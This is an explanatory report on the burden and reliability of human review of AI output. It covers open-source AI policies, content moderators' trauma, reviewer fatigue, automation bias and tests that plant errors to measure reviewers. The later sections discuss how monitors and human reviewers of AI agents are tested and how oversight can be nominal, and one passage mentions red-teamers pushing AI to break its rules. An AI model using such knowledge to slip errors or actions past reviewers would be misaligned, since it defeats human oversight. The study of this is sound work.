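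Open-source maintainers have no boss setting the pace, and they can close a pull request unread. Doing so may also hurt the project by turning away someone who would have become its next maintainer.

### Returning the work to the submitter

Some software projects have begun to write rules about who should check AI output. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub and found AI policies in 245, about 12%. They added 36 policies from other well-known projects and organisations. Of these 281 policies, 83% permit or encourage AI-assisted code and 15% forbid it. Two thirds require substantial human involvement, such as reviewing and testing the code before submitting it. Only 31% cover bug and security reports, although curl's experience suggests that these can be the worst part of the reviewing burden.

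About half of the policies require contributors to disclose that they used AI. Disclosure takes little effort and can help reviewers decide where to look. The Electron project asks for it for this reason and says it doesn't use it to police tools (Hora and Robbes, 2026, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*). But maintainers usually can't verify what contributors say. Reviewers are also more reluctant to accept code they believe an AI wrote, which puts honest contributors at a disadvantage to dishonest ones. And once nearly everyone uses AI, disclosure no longer helps reviewers tell careful work from careless work.

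Limits on submissions protect reviewers more directly. The coding tool Kilo Code asks contributors to have no more than three pull requests open at a time. PocketBase, a database project, temporarily stopped accepting pull requests from anyone but existing collaborators. A cap doesn't help when many people each send one careless change. Barring newcomers does, but it also keeps out beginners who would have learned the project and stayed. Even so, 71% of the practitioners Afroz and colleagues surveyed said they were likely to close submissions with obvious warning signs unread, while only 34% were likely to recruit more people to help sort submissions.

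Fees would make submitters bear some of the cost of review. In 2026 IJCAI, an international AI conference, charged $100 for a paper if any of its authors had another submission there, and used the money to support its reviewers. That is a small sum for a university laboratory but a large one for a student who wants to fix a bug in a free program. A refundable deposit would be fairer. If a $20 deposit were refunded on acceptance, someone whose work is accepted four times in five would lose an average of $4 per submission, and someone accepted once in twenty would lose $19. Even so, few people will pay a deposit to give their work away, so fees suit conferences and paid bug-hunting better than ordinary open-source contributions. Curl's reward scheme, by contrast, offered money for correct reports without charging for false ones.

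The most promising remedy is to make submitters prove that their work is sound before anyone reviews it. A bug fix could come with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, and a security report could come with a demonstration that the maintainer can run. Cornelißen's own group, which uses AI to search open-source projects for flaws, checks each finding and attaches reproducible evidence before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The group is describing its own product and works on a tiny scale, but the difference from Anthropic's 12% is large enough to take seriously.

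A chatbot can also write a convincing explanation, or a test that passes no matter what the code does. So proof works best when a machine can run it or the submitter has to answer questions about it. Rahman and colleagues found that 56% of reviewers would first ask a newcomer they suspected of careless AI use to demonstrate an understanding of the change.

The analyst might provide proof by marking the source of every figure. If that took the analyst 20 minutes and cut the manager's checking from 60 minutes to 30, the report would take a total of 110 minutes instead of 120. The analyst would still save 40 minutes, and the manager would lose only 10.

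## What does the work do to reviewers' health?

Reviewing AI output can harm people in two ways. Violent or sexual material can traumatise the people who review it, much as police officers and social workers can develop symptoms from other people's traumas. The contractors who compared sexualised photographs for Copilot faced this risk. A fast stream of reports or code can also exhaust a reviewer, even when nothing in it is upsetting, and a manager with twice as many AI-written reports to check runs that risk. Staff who read ChatGPT's most disturbing conversations, with more always waiting, can suffer both harms.

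### Distress among content moderators

The best evidence on how disturbing material affects reviewers comes from content moderators, who decide whether posts, images and videos break a platform's rules. They often have 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and may make thousands in a shift. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company in the entertainment industry. About 77% reported seeing hate speech and 34% child sexual abuse material.

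The moderators took the CORE-10, a ten-question test of psychological distress over the previous week, scored from 0 to 40. Of these moderators, 24.4% scored in the moderate-to-severe range, and a third scored 13 or higher, a level associated with clinical depression. In an earlier online survey by the same research group, the shares were 34.6% and 47.6%. That survey's response rate is unknown, and moderators with symptoms may have been more likely to answer. This is much less of a problem at the entertainment company, where 80% responded, but its moderators were also younger and had spent less time in the job.

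Neither survey included a comparison group, so the rates alone don't show how much distress the work causes. Spence and DeMarco cite a study in which 17.2% of students scored in the moderate-to-severe range. If students are the right comparison, about 28 of the 160 moderators would have scored that high anyway, and the work accounts for only 11 or 12 of the 39 who did. But Spence and DeMarco also cite a sample of 535 adults from the general population who averaged 4.7 on the test, compared with 10.7 for the moderators, which suggests a much larger effect.

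Neither group closely resembles the moderators, most of whom were men under 36 living in Asia. People doing other jobs for the same employer would make a better comparison, but they might not be better off than the moderators. Half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved. A survey of current staff also leaves out anyone who became too ill to continue, so it may well underestimate the harm.

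Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored almost five points higher on the CORE-10 than those who rarely saw any. They also had more symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from witnessing other people's suffering. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose–response effect, but moderators who saw such material weekly or monthly scored hardly worse than those who seldom did. The harm may come from daily exposure. But the researchers asked how often people saw content that upset them, not how violent it was, so moderators who were already distressed may simply have found more of the same material upsetting.

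A diagnosis requires more than a high score on a questionnaire. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderator with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which can cause intrusive memories and constant alertness. This single case shows that moderators can develop PTSD but not how often they do.

"Red-teamers", who test AI systems by trying to get them to break their own rules, have to produce disturbing material themselves. They document each result and how harmful it could be, then start again. *When Testing AI Tests Us* compares their risks with those of moderators and describes a 2024 talk in which four of Meta's red-teamers asked the audience to be kind to such teams. Red-teamers have to imagine the harm before reading it, which may make it harder to stay detached, but we can't tell from the evidence on moderators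 whether this makes the work more damaging.

### Sama

Some of the most serious injuries occurred at the Nairobi office of Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco. From November 2021, its staff labelled passages of text for OpenAI, many of them describing child abuse, murder or torture. OpenAI wanted the labels to train a classifier to keep such material away from ChatGPT's users. A TIME investigation revealed that the workers were paid under $2 an hour. They told TIME they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes, while Sama put the number at 70. One worker had recurring visions after reading a graphic sexual passage, so text alone can also cause lasting distress. Sama ended the work in February 2022, months earlier than planned.

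Sama also did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes Wabe, a former university science teacher who began to see his friends' faces in the shadows after a few weeks in the job. Another moderator, Daniel Motaung, lost his job in 2019 after organising a strike. In May 2022 he sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, alleging widespread trauma, pay as low as $1.50 an hour and union-busting. Sama denied wrongdoing. It left content moderation in 2023 and later said it regretted taking on the work.

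More former moderators sued, and in 2024 their medical assessments became public. Of 144 people assessed, 81%, or about 117, had severe or extremely severe symptoms of PTSD, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. A clinical assessment is much stronger evidence of illness than a questionnaire, but this figure doesn't give the rate among all of Sama's moderators, because people with severe symptoms have more reason to join a lawsuit. The court still has to decide how far the work caused their symptoms and who is responsible.

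Sama moved into labelling data for AI systems, which it described as less harmful. Some of that work involved private footage from Meta's smart glasses, including footage of people having sex or using the bathroom. Meta ended the contract in 2026, and Sama announced 1,108 redundancies, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reported that Sama promised counselling to those who lost their jobs.

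Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reported on another lawsuit, in which 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings from Meta and Sama, an average of 120 million each. One claimant accuses the companies of intimidating workers and dismissing those who did not comply.

In November 2026 Sama told its creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets, citing the lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Moderators who win their cases may collect little from Sama, so a lot depends on whether they can hold Meta liable. Ngugi (2026) explains in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that the litigation tests whether Meta can avoid responsibility for the moderators' welfare because it never formally employed them.

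### Which protections work

Employers can make the material less shocking, reduce the time people spend with it, or help them cope. Researchers have tested the first approach most directly. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) summarises three studies in which blurring and image filters reduced negative feelings without making the work less efficient. In one of them, from 2019, Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan found that showing images in greyscale improved reviewers' mood, while complete blurring made the work difficult. A greyscale setting costs almost nothing, so employers have little reason not to offer it. But feeling better during a shift doesn't prove that a moderator is less likely to be ill a year later, and greyscale doesn't help someone who has to read a violent conversation.

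Cheerful distractions may even increase stress. In another study that Savio and colleagues cite, researchers showed moderators cute or awe-inspiring images during breaks, and the moderators with at least two years' experience reported more stress.

Counselling has a mixed record. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who used their employer's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but were not significantly less distressed overall. The people who seek counselling may have been worse off to begin with, so this doesn't prove that it fails to reduce distress. About 61% of moderators said the service made them feel heard or valued, and 40% thought it improved their mental health. About 31% had at least some concern about confidentiality, and these moderators reported more distress and trauma. An employer that pays for counselling should make sure that managers can't find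 out who uses it or what they say.

The longest test of a full programme comes from TaskUs, an outsourcing company that gives moderators paid time for training in resilience skills, such as calming the nervous system. Savio and colleagues, all TaskUs employees, surveyed 311 moderators over 18 months, starting in their first three months in the job. Average scores for secondary traumatic stress barely changed. Burnout rose by 1.2 points on a scale from 10 to 50, and satisfaction from helping others fell by 1.6 points on a similar scale.

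Those results are encouraging but don't show that the training worked. The study had no control group, and the researchers argue that withholding support from people at risk would be unethical. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological resilience before hiring them. Only 131 of the 311 moderators completed the last stage, and the researchers couldn't tell how many of the rest had quit. Average stress rose from 12.0 (low) among newcomers to 15.1 (moderate) at the last stage. No moderator had a stress score at both points, so the researchers couldn't test whether individuals had become more stressed.

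To learn more without denying anyone support, TaskUs could compare two versions of the training, as Savio and colleagues suggest. It could also introduce the programme at its offices in a random order, since few companies can start everywhere at once.

There is less direct evidence for exposure limits and job rotation. Spence and DeMarco recommend rotating content types and requiring breaks, which have reduced distress in other jobs with high exposure. In their own data, weekly exposure seemed to do little harm, which offers some support for having five moderators each handle the worst material one day a week so that nobody sees it daily. But if the apparent difference between daily and weekly exposure is misleading, rotation would only spread the injury among more people. An employer could test this fairly cheaply by rotating some teams before others and comparing their symptoms.

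### What moderators' unions demand

Motaung's lawyers sent Sama twelve demands in 2022, including adequate healthcare and insurance, better pay, and compliance with Kenya's labour and health laws. In 2023 workers from Sama and other outsourcing companies helped form the African Content Moderators Union. UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, has called for round-the-clock mental health support, limits on exposure to traumatic material, and an end to unrealistic quotas.

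Employers will probably find the demand about quotas the hardest to accept, because shorter exposure means hiring more people to review the same volume. But the other protections depend on it. One former Sama worker, Grace, told Tech Policy Press that Meta's software tracked everything from her bathroom breaks to her daily productivity. A moderator who is tracked this closely may hesitate to step away after a disturbing video, even if the rules allow it.

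The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation that focuses on African technology, wants compensation for affected workers, investigations into the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing, according to Ngugi. Compensation matters especially to former moderators, who have lost access to whatever counselling their employer provided.

### Exhaustion from ordinary output

Harmless text can also exhaust a reviewer. Mary Tate and Haibo Yang of Victoria University of Wellington held a panel discussion with people from industry in 2026 and spoke to organisations that use AI. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, they describe how someone with little knowledge of a subject can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours correcting and rewriting.

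The person who drafted such a report used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%. Tate and Yang say the proportions have now reversed, so if AI halves the total time, the reviewer still spends twice as long on a report as before. Reviewers who can't keep up sometimes let a report through unchecked, and Tate and Yang heard of burnout, low job satisfaction and high turnover among these experts. They don't say how many people they spoke to, so their account is better evidence of how the overload arises than of how common it is.

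The numbers are firmer for programmers. Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). They asked 322 of the respondents how reviewing had changed since colleagues began writing code with AI. Of these, 56% felt more mentally drained by reviewing, while 24% disagreed, and 53% said they had less patience and focus. In another part of the survey, 42% felt more pressure to review quickly and 13% felt less.

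The 322 respondents relied on memory to compare the present with the past, and over 90% of the people invited didn't answer the survey. Even so, more than twice as many reported extra strain as denied it, at a company that gives developers plenty of access to AI tools. "Drained" is a much milder complaint than PTSD. Newman and colleagues didn't test for depression or burnout, so their results show that the work has become more tiring, but not that it makes people ill.

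Consultants at Boston Consulting Group looked for the same problem in a survey of 1,488 American workers across many occupations (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026, *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*). Those who had to oversee AI closely reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*. Some described a "buzzing" or mental fog that made them step away from the computer.

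About 14% of the workers who used AI said they had experienced "brain fry", which the researchers define as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's cognitive capacity. The share was 26% in marketing and 6% in legal departments, according to The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reported that the question was whether workers had *ever* experienced it, so 14% is not the share suffering at any one time. Of the workers who had experienced it, 34% wanted to leave their jobs, compared with 25% of those who had not. The survey can't show whether AI made them want to leave or whether people in badly run workplaces both feel worn out and want to quit. BCG also sells advice on adopting AI, so it stands to gain from a problem that better management can solve.

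### Why checking can be more tiring than writing

In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026), several software professionals said that reviewing AI-written code took longer or tired them more than writing it themselves. Of 121 respondents in 26 countries, 59 described extra work and 13 reported no difficulty. These counts are a poor measure of how common the problem is, because the question asked for experiences in which AI had made the job harder. The respondents' explanations are more useful. They said they had to work out the purpose of code they didn't write and find logical errors in code that looked clean, and that they remained responsible for code over which they had less control.

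One practitioner quoted by Agarwal and colleagues felt more drained after a few hours of reading AI-generated code than after writing code for twice as long. *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* (2026) draws on 1,054 responses from people in academic settings, some of whom described exhaustion from repeatedly checking outputs or sore eyes from reading them.

The remedies for this kind of fatigue are mostly untested. Garousi (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, suggests setting fixed times for review, keeping it separate from drafting, and alternating AI-heavy tasks with other work. The advice comes from eight sources, mostly blogs and similar writing, and from projects with industry partners. It sounds sensible, but fixed review times only help if the employer accepts that some outputs will have to wait. In the BCG survey, workers whose managers trained and supported them reported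 less brain fry, and those whose organisations valued work-life balance had 28% lower fatigue scores. However, these workplaces may also be better in other ways that explain the difference.

### Why both harms stay hidden

Nondisclosure agreements discourage reviewers from describing what they see. A moderator who isn't sure what the agreement covers may not tell a partner or an outside therapist about a video they can't stop thinking about. If they also distrust the employer's counsellor, they may have nobody to talk to. Someone reviewing ordinary reports has less reason to worry about what they tell a therapist, but an agreement that protects clients' information can still make it risky to show a journalist or regulator how many reports arrive each day.

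When workers speak out, their colleagues can also lose their jobs. Grace and several co-workers believed Sama had lost the Meta contract because a Swedish newspaper exposed what workers saw in the smart-glasses footage. Meta said that Sama didn't meet its standards. Whatever the reason, other workers could easily conclude that it is safer not to speak out.

When a platform outsources review, it decides how much material people review, but the contractor deals with their sick leave. The platform can therefore buy decisions without learning how many moderators became ill making them. The contractor knows more, but it could lose the client if it published poor health figures. Freelance raters are even harder to track, because an exhausted one may stop accepting tasks.

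Companies also have legal reasons to keep research private. Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish court that attributed a moderator's mental illness to his work, and another case in which Meta settled over psychological injuries. A company that measures distress among its moderators creates evidence that the moderators could use against it. The company that let Spence and DeMarco survey its staff would not allow them to share the data.

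Even without secrecy, overload is easy to miss because it can look like productivity. Tate and Yang warn that when an expert reviewer burns out and resigns, the replacement may be a more junior colleague who trusts AI more and signs off faster. The company's records would then show a shorter review queue.

### Does AI triage spare reviewers?

A classifier that chooses which outputs reviewers see could protect them by handling the worst material itself, or it could send them mostly that material. The earlier example of 2.5 billion outputs a day shows how both could happen, if we assume for simplicity that every harmful output is disturbing to read and that reviewers see only what the classifier sends them.

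| Method | Reviewers on duty | Disturbing outputs people see per day | How often one reviewer sees one |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 3.5 million | 25,000 | Every 140 days |
| People read the flags | 35,000 | 22,500 | Every day and a half |
| People read the flags, with a tenth as many false alarms | 3,800 | 22,500 | Six a day |
| As above, but the classifier blocks half the harmful outputs itself | 3,600 | 11,250 | Three a day |

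Triage reduces the number of disturbing outputs people see by only a tenth, and it concentrates them on one reviewer in a hundred. A more accurate classifier concentrates them further, because it removes false alarms, which were the harmless part of the job. People see substantially fewer disturbing outputs only when the company lets the classifier act alone on some of the material. Even then, the remaining reviewers see far more of them each day than they would if everyone shared the reading.

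Spence and DeMarco think AI filtering gives moderators limited protection, because they still have to examine what it flags. Serious cases, such as death threats, are also often the ones a company most wants a person to judge. But machines most easily recognise the clearest violations, which may include some of the most graphic. Moderators would then get more borderline cases, such as a war photograph that might be news or propaganda. These take more thought but may be less shocking. The sorting is also imperfect. At TaskUs, teams assigned to the worst material also saw harmless posts, and teams with milder work sometimes saw clearly harmful ones.

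It isn't clear which effect is stronger, because neither Spence and DeMarco nor Savio and colleagues compared moderators' health before and after a classifier took over part of their work. A platform could find out by recording how many disturbing items each moderator sees and for how long. A workforce average would not be enough, because it could fall while a small team's exposure rose sharply.

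AI assistance has not clearly eased the strain on people who review ordinary output either. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it made them faster. But people who used AI for review were slightly more likely to have trouble keeping up, perhaps because those with the longest queues had the most reason to try it. The BCG survey suggests that AI helps when it replaces repetitive tasks. Workers who used it that way had 15% lower burnout scores, while those who had to oversee it closely were more tired.

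## Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

Human reviewers often miss errors they are capable of recognising. Psychologists studied the reasons long before chatbots existed: people trust a machine that is usually right, lose concentration when they monitor something for a long time, and overlook things that rarely appear. Recent experiments have also found that some reviewers make good AI output worse, and that others don't know enough to judge it.

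### Trusting a machine that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes the classic experiment, which put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator. Half flew with an automated aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and the other half had only their instruments. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) found that the students without the aid performed better.

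Automated aids can lead people into two kinds of error. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the aid didn't alert them, as when a programmer overlooks a bug because the automated reviewer didn't mention it. In an error of commission, they follow a wrong recommendation even though other information contradicts it, as when a lawyer cites a case that ChatGPT invented.

Experts can also be misled by wrong AI outputs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. For each one, they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong.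 For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Those figures don't apply directly to hospitals, because the product was imaginary and 30% of its later suggestions were wrong. A real tool that made that many mistakes would probably lose its users' trust. A tool that was wrong only 2% of the time would do less damage overall, but radiologists might be even more inclined to believe it when it was wrong.

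### Long watches and rare targets

In 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Mackworth had people watch a clock hand and report its rare irregular movements. They detected fewer of these as time went on. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* reports that the tests lasted more than two hours and that even highly motivated people couldn't stay attentive that long without making mistakes.

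Mackworth's result applies best to people who watch a system as it runs, such as a programmer following an agent's commands as they scroll past. Reviewing finished documents is easier in one respect, because a document stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, while the clock hand's movement was over in a moment.

The rarity of mistakes is a bigger problem for people who review finished outputs. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when these are rare. Their targets can be even rarer than those in the experiment. In North American breast screening,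 about three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

Harmful outputs may be similarly rare among the AI outputs flagged for human review. In the earlier triage example, they made up fewer than 1% of flagged outputs. If reviewers missed 30% of them, as Wolfe's searchers did with their targets, instead of the assumed 20%, they would catch about 2,250 fewer a day. A classifier with fewer false alarms would therefore help by cutting the workload and by making real cases common enough for reviewers to expect them.

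The same effect means that reviewers may miss a larger share of errors as an AI system improves, though the total number they miss should still fall. At Wolfe's rates, people who searched 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 targets (7%) when targets were common and 3 of 10 (30%) when they were rare.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. If this is right, teaching reviewers what errors look like won't be enough, because many reviewers who miss an error already know what it looks like.

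### Reviewers who make good work worse

A reviewer can also make a good output worse. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a randomised trial at Yale in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed work tasks, either alone or with one of 13 AI models. Experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7. On analysis and writing tasks, people working alone averaged 3.52, and people who used a model averaged about 4.35, no matter how good the model was. The best models working alone scored above 6.

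People improved on the answers of the weakest models, which scored about 3.3 to 3.7 on their own, but people working with the strongest models scored lower than those models did alone. Merali concludes that participants actively degraded the strong models' work.

The trial is an imperfect test of review because participants got a task and a chatbot, not a finished draft to check. Someone who asked the chatbot a few narrow questions may never have seen the answer that would have scored 6. Participants also had no financial reason to aim above a 5, the grade at which their pay doubled from $15 to $30. But the average grade was well below 5, so many people using the strongest models would have earned more by submitting the model's own answer unchanged. Better models still helped somewhat, since each year of model progress cut the time people took by about 8%.

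A 2024 trial of 50 physicians had a similar result. Those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial found a modest benefit from such help, and that other work suggests doctors gain more if they are trained to use AI.

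Experiments with research abstracts are closer to ordinary review because the participants received a complete text. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026) generated an AI abstract for each of 45 computer-science papers. They paid people with relevant expertise to edit either the AI's abstract or the original so that other experts would accept it. Editors who didn't know where the text came from made fewer changes to the AI's abstracts than to the originals, often because they found the AI's more readable. The difference largely disappeared when editors were told the source.

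The lighter editing could be a sign of complacency, but it doesn't seem to have done any harm. The experts who judged the edited abstracts were about as likely to accept those drafted by an AI as those drafted by a person.

*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) analyzed keystrokes from 869 of these editing sessions. Editors improved the weakest passages, tended to damage the strongest, and did not raise the quality of the abstracts overall. Some of this pattern would appear even if people edited at random, since a passage with a very high score has more room to fall than to rise. The scores came from automated measures of style, such as how clearly a sentence identifies who did what, so they don't measure whether the editors corrected factual errors or introduced new ones.

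### Reviewers who cannot judge

Some reviewers don't know enough to tell a right answer from a wrong one. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people in this position with two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In the first experiment, 192 people guessed an answer, then questioned a chatbot that they knew was usually but not always right, and could then revise their answer. The chatbot helped them a lot, but they would have scored higher still by accepting its answer every time.

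The second experiment gave people far more opportunity to check. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to answer 48 questions each. For each question, the freelancers recorded a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They still did no better than GPT-4 alone, and the research made them more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones.

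Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in a conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims leading to it. For example, an answer about a contract may state the legal rule correctly and then misapply it. A reader without legal training looks up the rule, finds it is real, and wrongly concludes that the whole answer is correct.

The table compares people with and without AI in these experiments. In every row, the AI alone did at least slightly better than people who used it.

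| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business analysis and writing (Merali) | 3.5 out of 7 | Above 6 (best models) | 4.35 out of 7 |
| Diagnosis, 50 physicians | 74% | About 90% | 76% |
| Specialist questions, after a chat with the AI (Recchia and colleagues) | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Specialist questions, after 20 minutes' research (Recchia and colleagues) | 73% | 75% | 73–74% |

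In the last row, the people without AI were a separate group of only ten. Two of them got nearly 90% of the questions right, more than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. The group is too small to prove much, but their scores suggest that a capable person may sometimes do better without seeing the AI's answer.

Both experiments used models that are now old. Newer ones are right more often, so a reviewer without expertise would find it even harder to improve on them. If the reviewer can do no better than agree, the review costs money and protects nobody, even though the reviewer's signature counts as a safeguard under some laws.

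### When reviewers do help

In three of the four comparisons, the AI was clearly better at the task than the people who used it. Recchia and colleagues summarise an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, in which people and AI working together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. But when people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both. Merali's participants fit this pattern by raising the weakest models' grades by more than half a point.

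AI has improved so much since 2023 that there are now fewer tasks reviewers can judge better than it can. Reviewers may still help when they have information the AI lacks. For example, a manager may know that a client closed one of its offices last week, which a model couldn't infer from the documents it was given. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and found that people had probably succeeded partly because they already knew some answers that the model got wrong.

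Reviewers' expertise and authority also seem to matter. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) concludes that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable. Three experts with doctoral-level training judged 280 research runs without knowing which set-up had produced each one. In the set-up with the tightest oversight, a lead researcher could refuse to publish. A run counted as a success if the researcher stopped it because of a design flaw, which is reasonable for a test of whether bad work gets through. However, the failure count doesn't show how much sound work a very cautious researcher would also have stopped.

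Independent evidence can help too, if the reviewer knows how to use it. In an earlier paper also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) tested a range of AI models with 300 professional translators. Their grades did rise, by 0.18 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model. One likely reason is that translators can compare each sentence with the original. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people reviewing court default judgments were more accurate and over 25% faster with an AI assistant that cited its evidence.

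*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives three conditions for effective oversight: errors a person can detect, an overseer able to identify them, and interventions that work. An employer can easily claim to meet all three. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep up the appearance of control while weakening it in practice. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to judge independently.

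### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

Employers can plant errors to find out how many a reviewer misses, since approval records, such as the silent approvals at the software company described earlier, can't show this. An expert takes real outputs, introduces mistakes of the kind that matter, and puts the altered outputs into the normal queue unmarked. The employer counts how many mistakes the reviewer catches and removes the rest before anyone acts on them.

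Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 5% of them wrong, and the test shows that the reviewer catches 60% of errors. Of the 50 wrong outputs, the reviewer catches and corrects 30, and the other 20 get through. So 2% of the outputs remain wrong:

remaining errors = e × (1 − c) = 5% × 40% = 2%

where e is the system's error rate and c is the share of errors the reviewer catches. Review has removed more than half the errors, which may be plenty for marketing emails but far too few for prescriptions.

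The calculation leaves out any damage the reviewer does. If the reviewer introduces an error into a share s of the sound outputs, the total becomes

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s

If the reviewer introduces errors into 1% of the correct outputs, almost 3% of all outputs end up wrong instead of 2%. Above about 3.2%, the reviewer adds more errors than they remove. When the AI's own error rate falls to 1%, that limit drops to 0.6%. A reviewer can therefore start to do more harm than good as the AI improves, even if their own performance stays the same. Employers should also include correct outputs in the test and check whether the reviewer introduces errors into them.

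Sound outputs also show whether a reviewer is perceptive or merely strict, since someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error. *Beyond detection rate*, a paper about research on attention, recommends a method called signal detection theory for separating the two. Its standard measure is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of errors the reviewer catches, F is the share of sound outputs they wrongly reject, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of sound outputs scores about 1.9. So does one who catches 80% and wrongly rejects 15%. They are equally good at telling the difference, but the stricter one would catch ten more errors in the 1,000 outputs and reject 95 more sound ones. Which reviewer is preferable depends on what each kind of mistake costs.

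The test needs a fair number of planted errors. If 5% of outputs are wrong before review and a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%, so between 1.5% and 2.5% of outputs remain wrong. With only 25 planted errors and the same share caught, roughly 1% to 3% of outputs would remain wrong.

Regulators in other fields already require tests that use cases with known answers. Airport screeners in the United States see fictitious weapons projected onto their live X-ray images. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results are known to the regulator but not to them, and they face sanctions if they fail. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) proposes that AI companies plant flaws in their internal AI agents' work and report how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers.

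Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which has already tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in this way. The researchers know of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic has acknowledged that it didn't evaluate its human review step extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week and people read about 50, so adding a few planted transcripts would take little effort.

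### Why a test can flatter the reviewer

Pistillo and colleagues expect planted errors to overstate how many real ones people catch, because reviewers behave differently if they suspect a test. Planted errors may also be easier to spot. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on contradictions that another AI inserted into papers, acknowledges that the inserted text may read unnaturally. Some kinds of error are much harder to find than others. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI review tools on them. Between them the tools caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions of information. People might do better or worse on deletions, but a test that only inserts mistakes would not measure this.

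Planting errors also makes errors more common. If an employer adds 100 planted errors to a queue of 2,000 outputs that already contains 100 errors, the reviewer will see errors almost twice as often. The research on rare targets suggests that the reviewer will catch a larger share of them, at least until the test ends.

The most serious difficulty is that an AI's own mistakes may be unusually convincing. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure this:

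ρ = share of the AI's own errors the reviewer misses ÷ share of independently planted errors the reviewer misses

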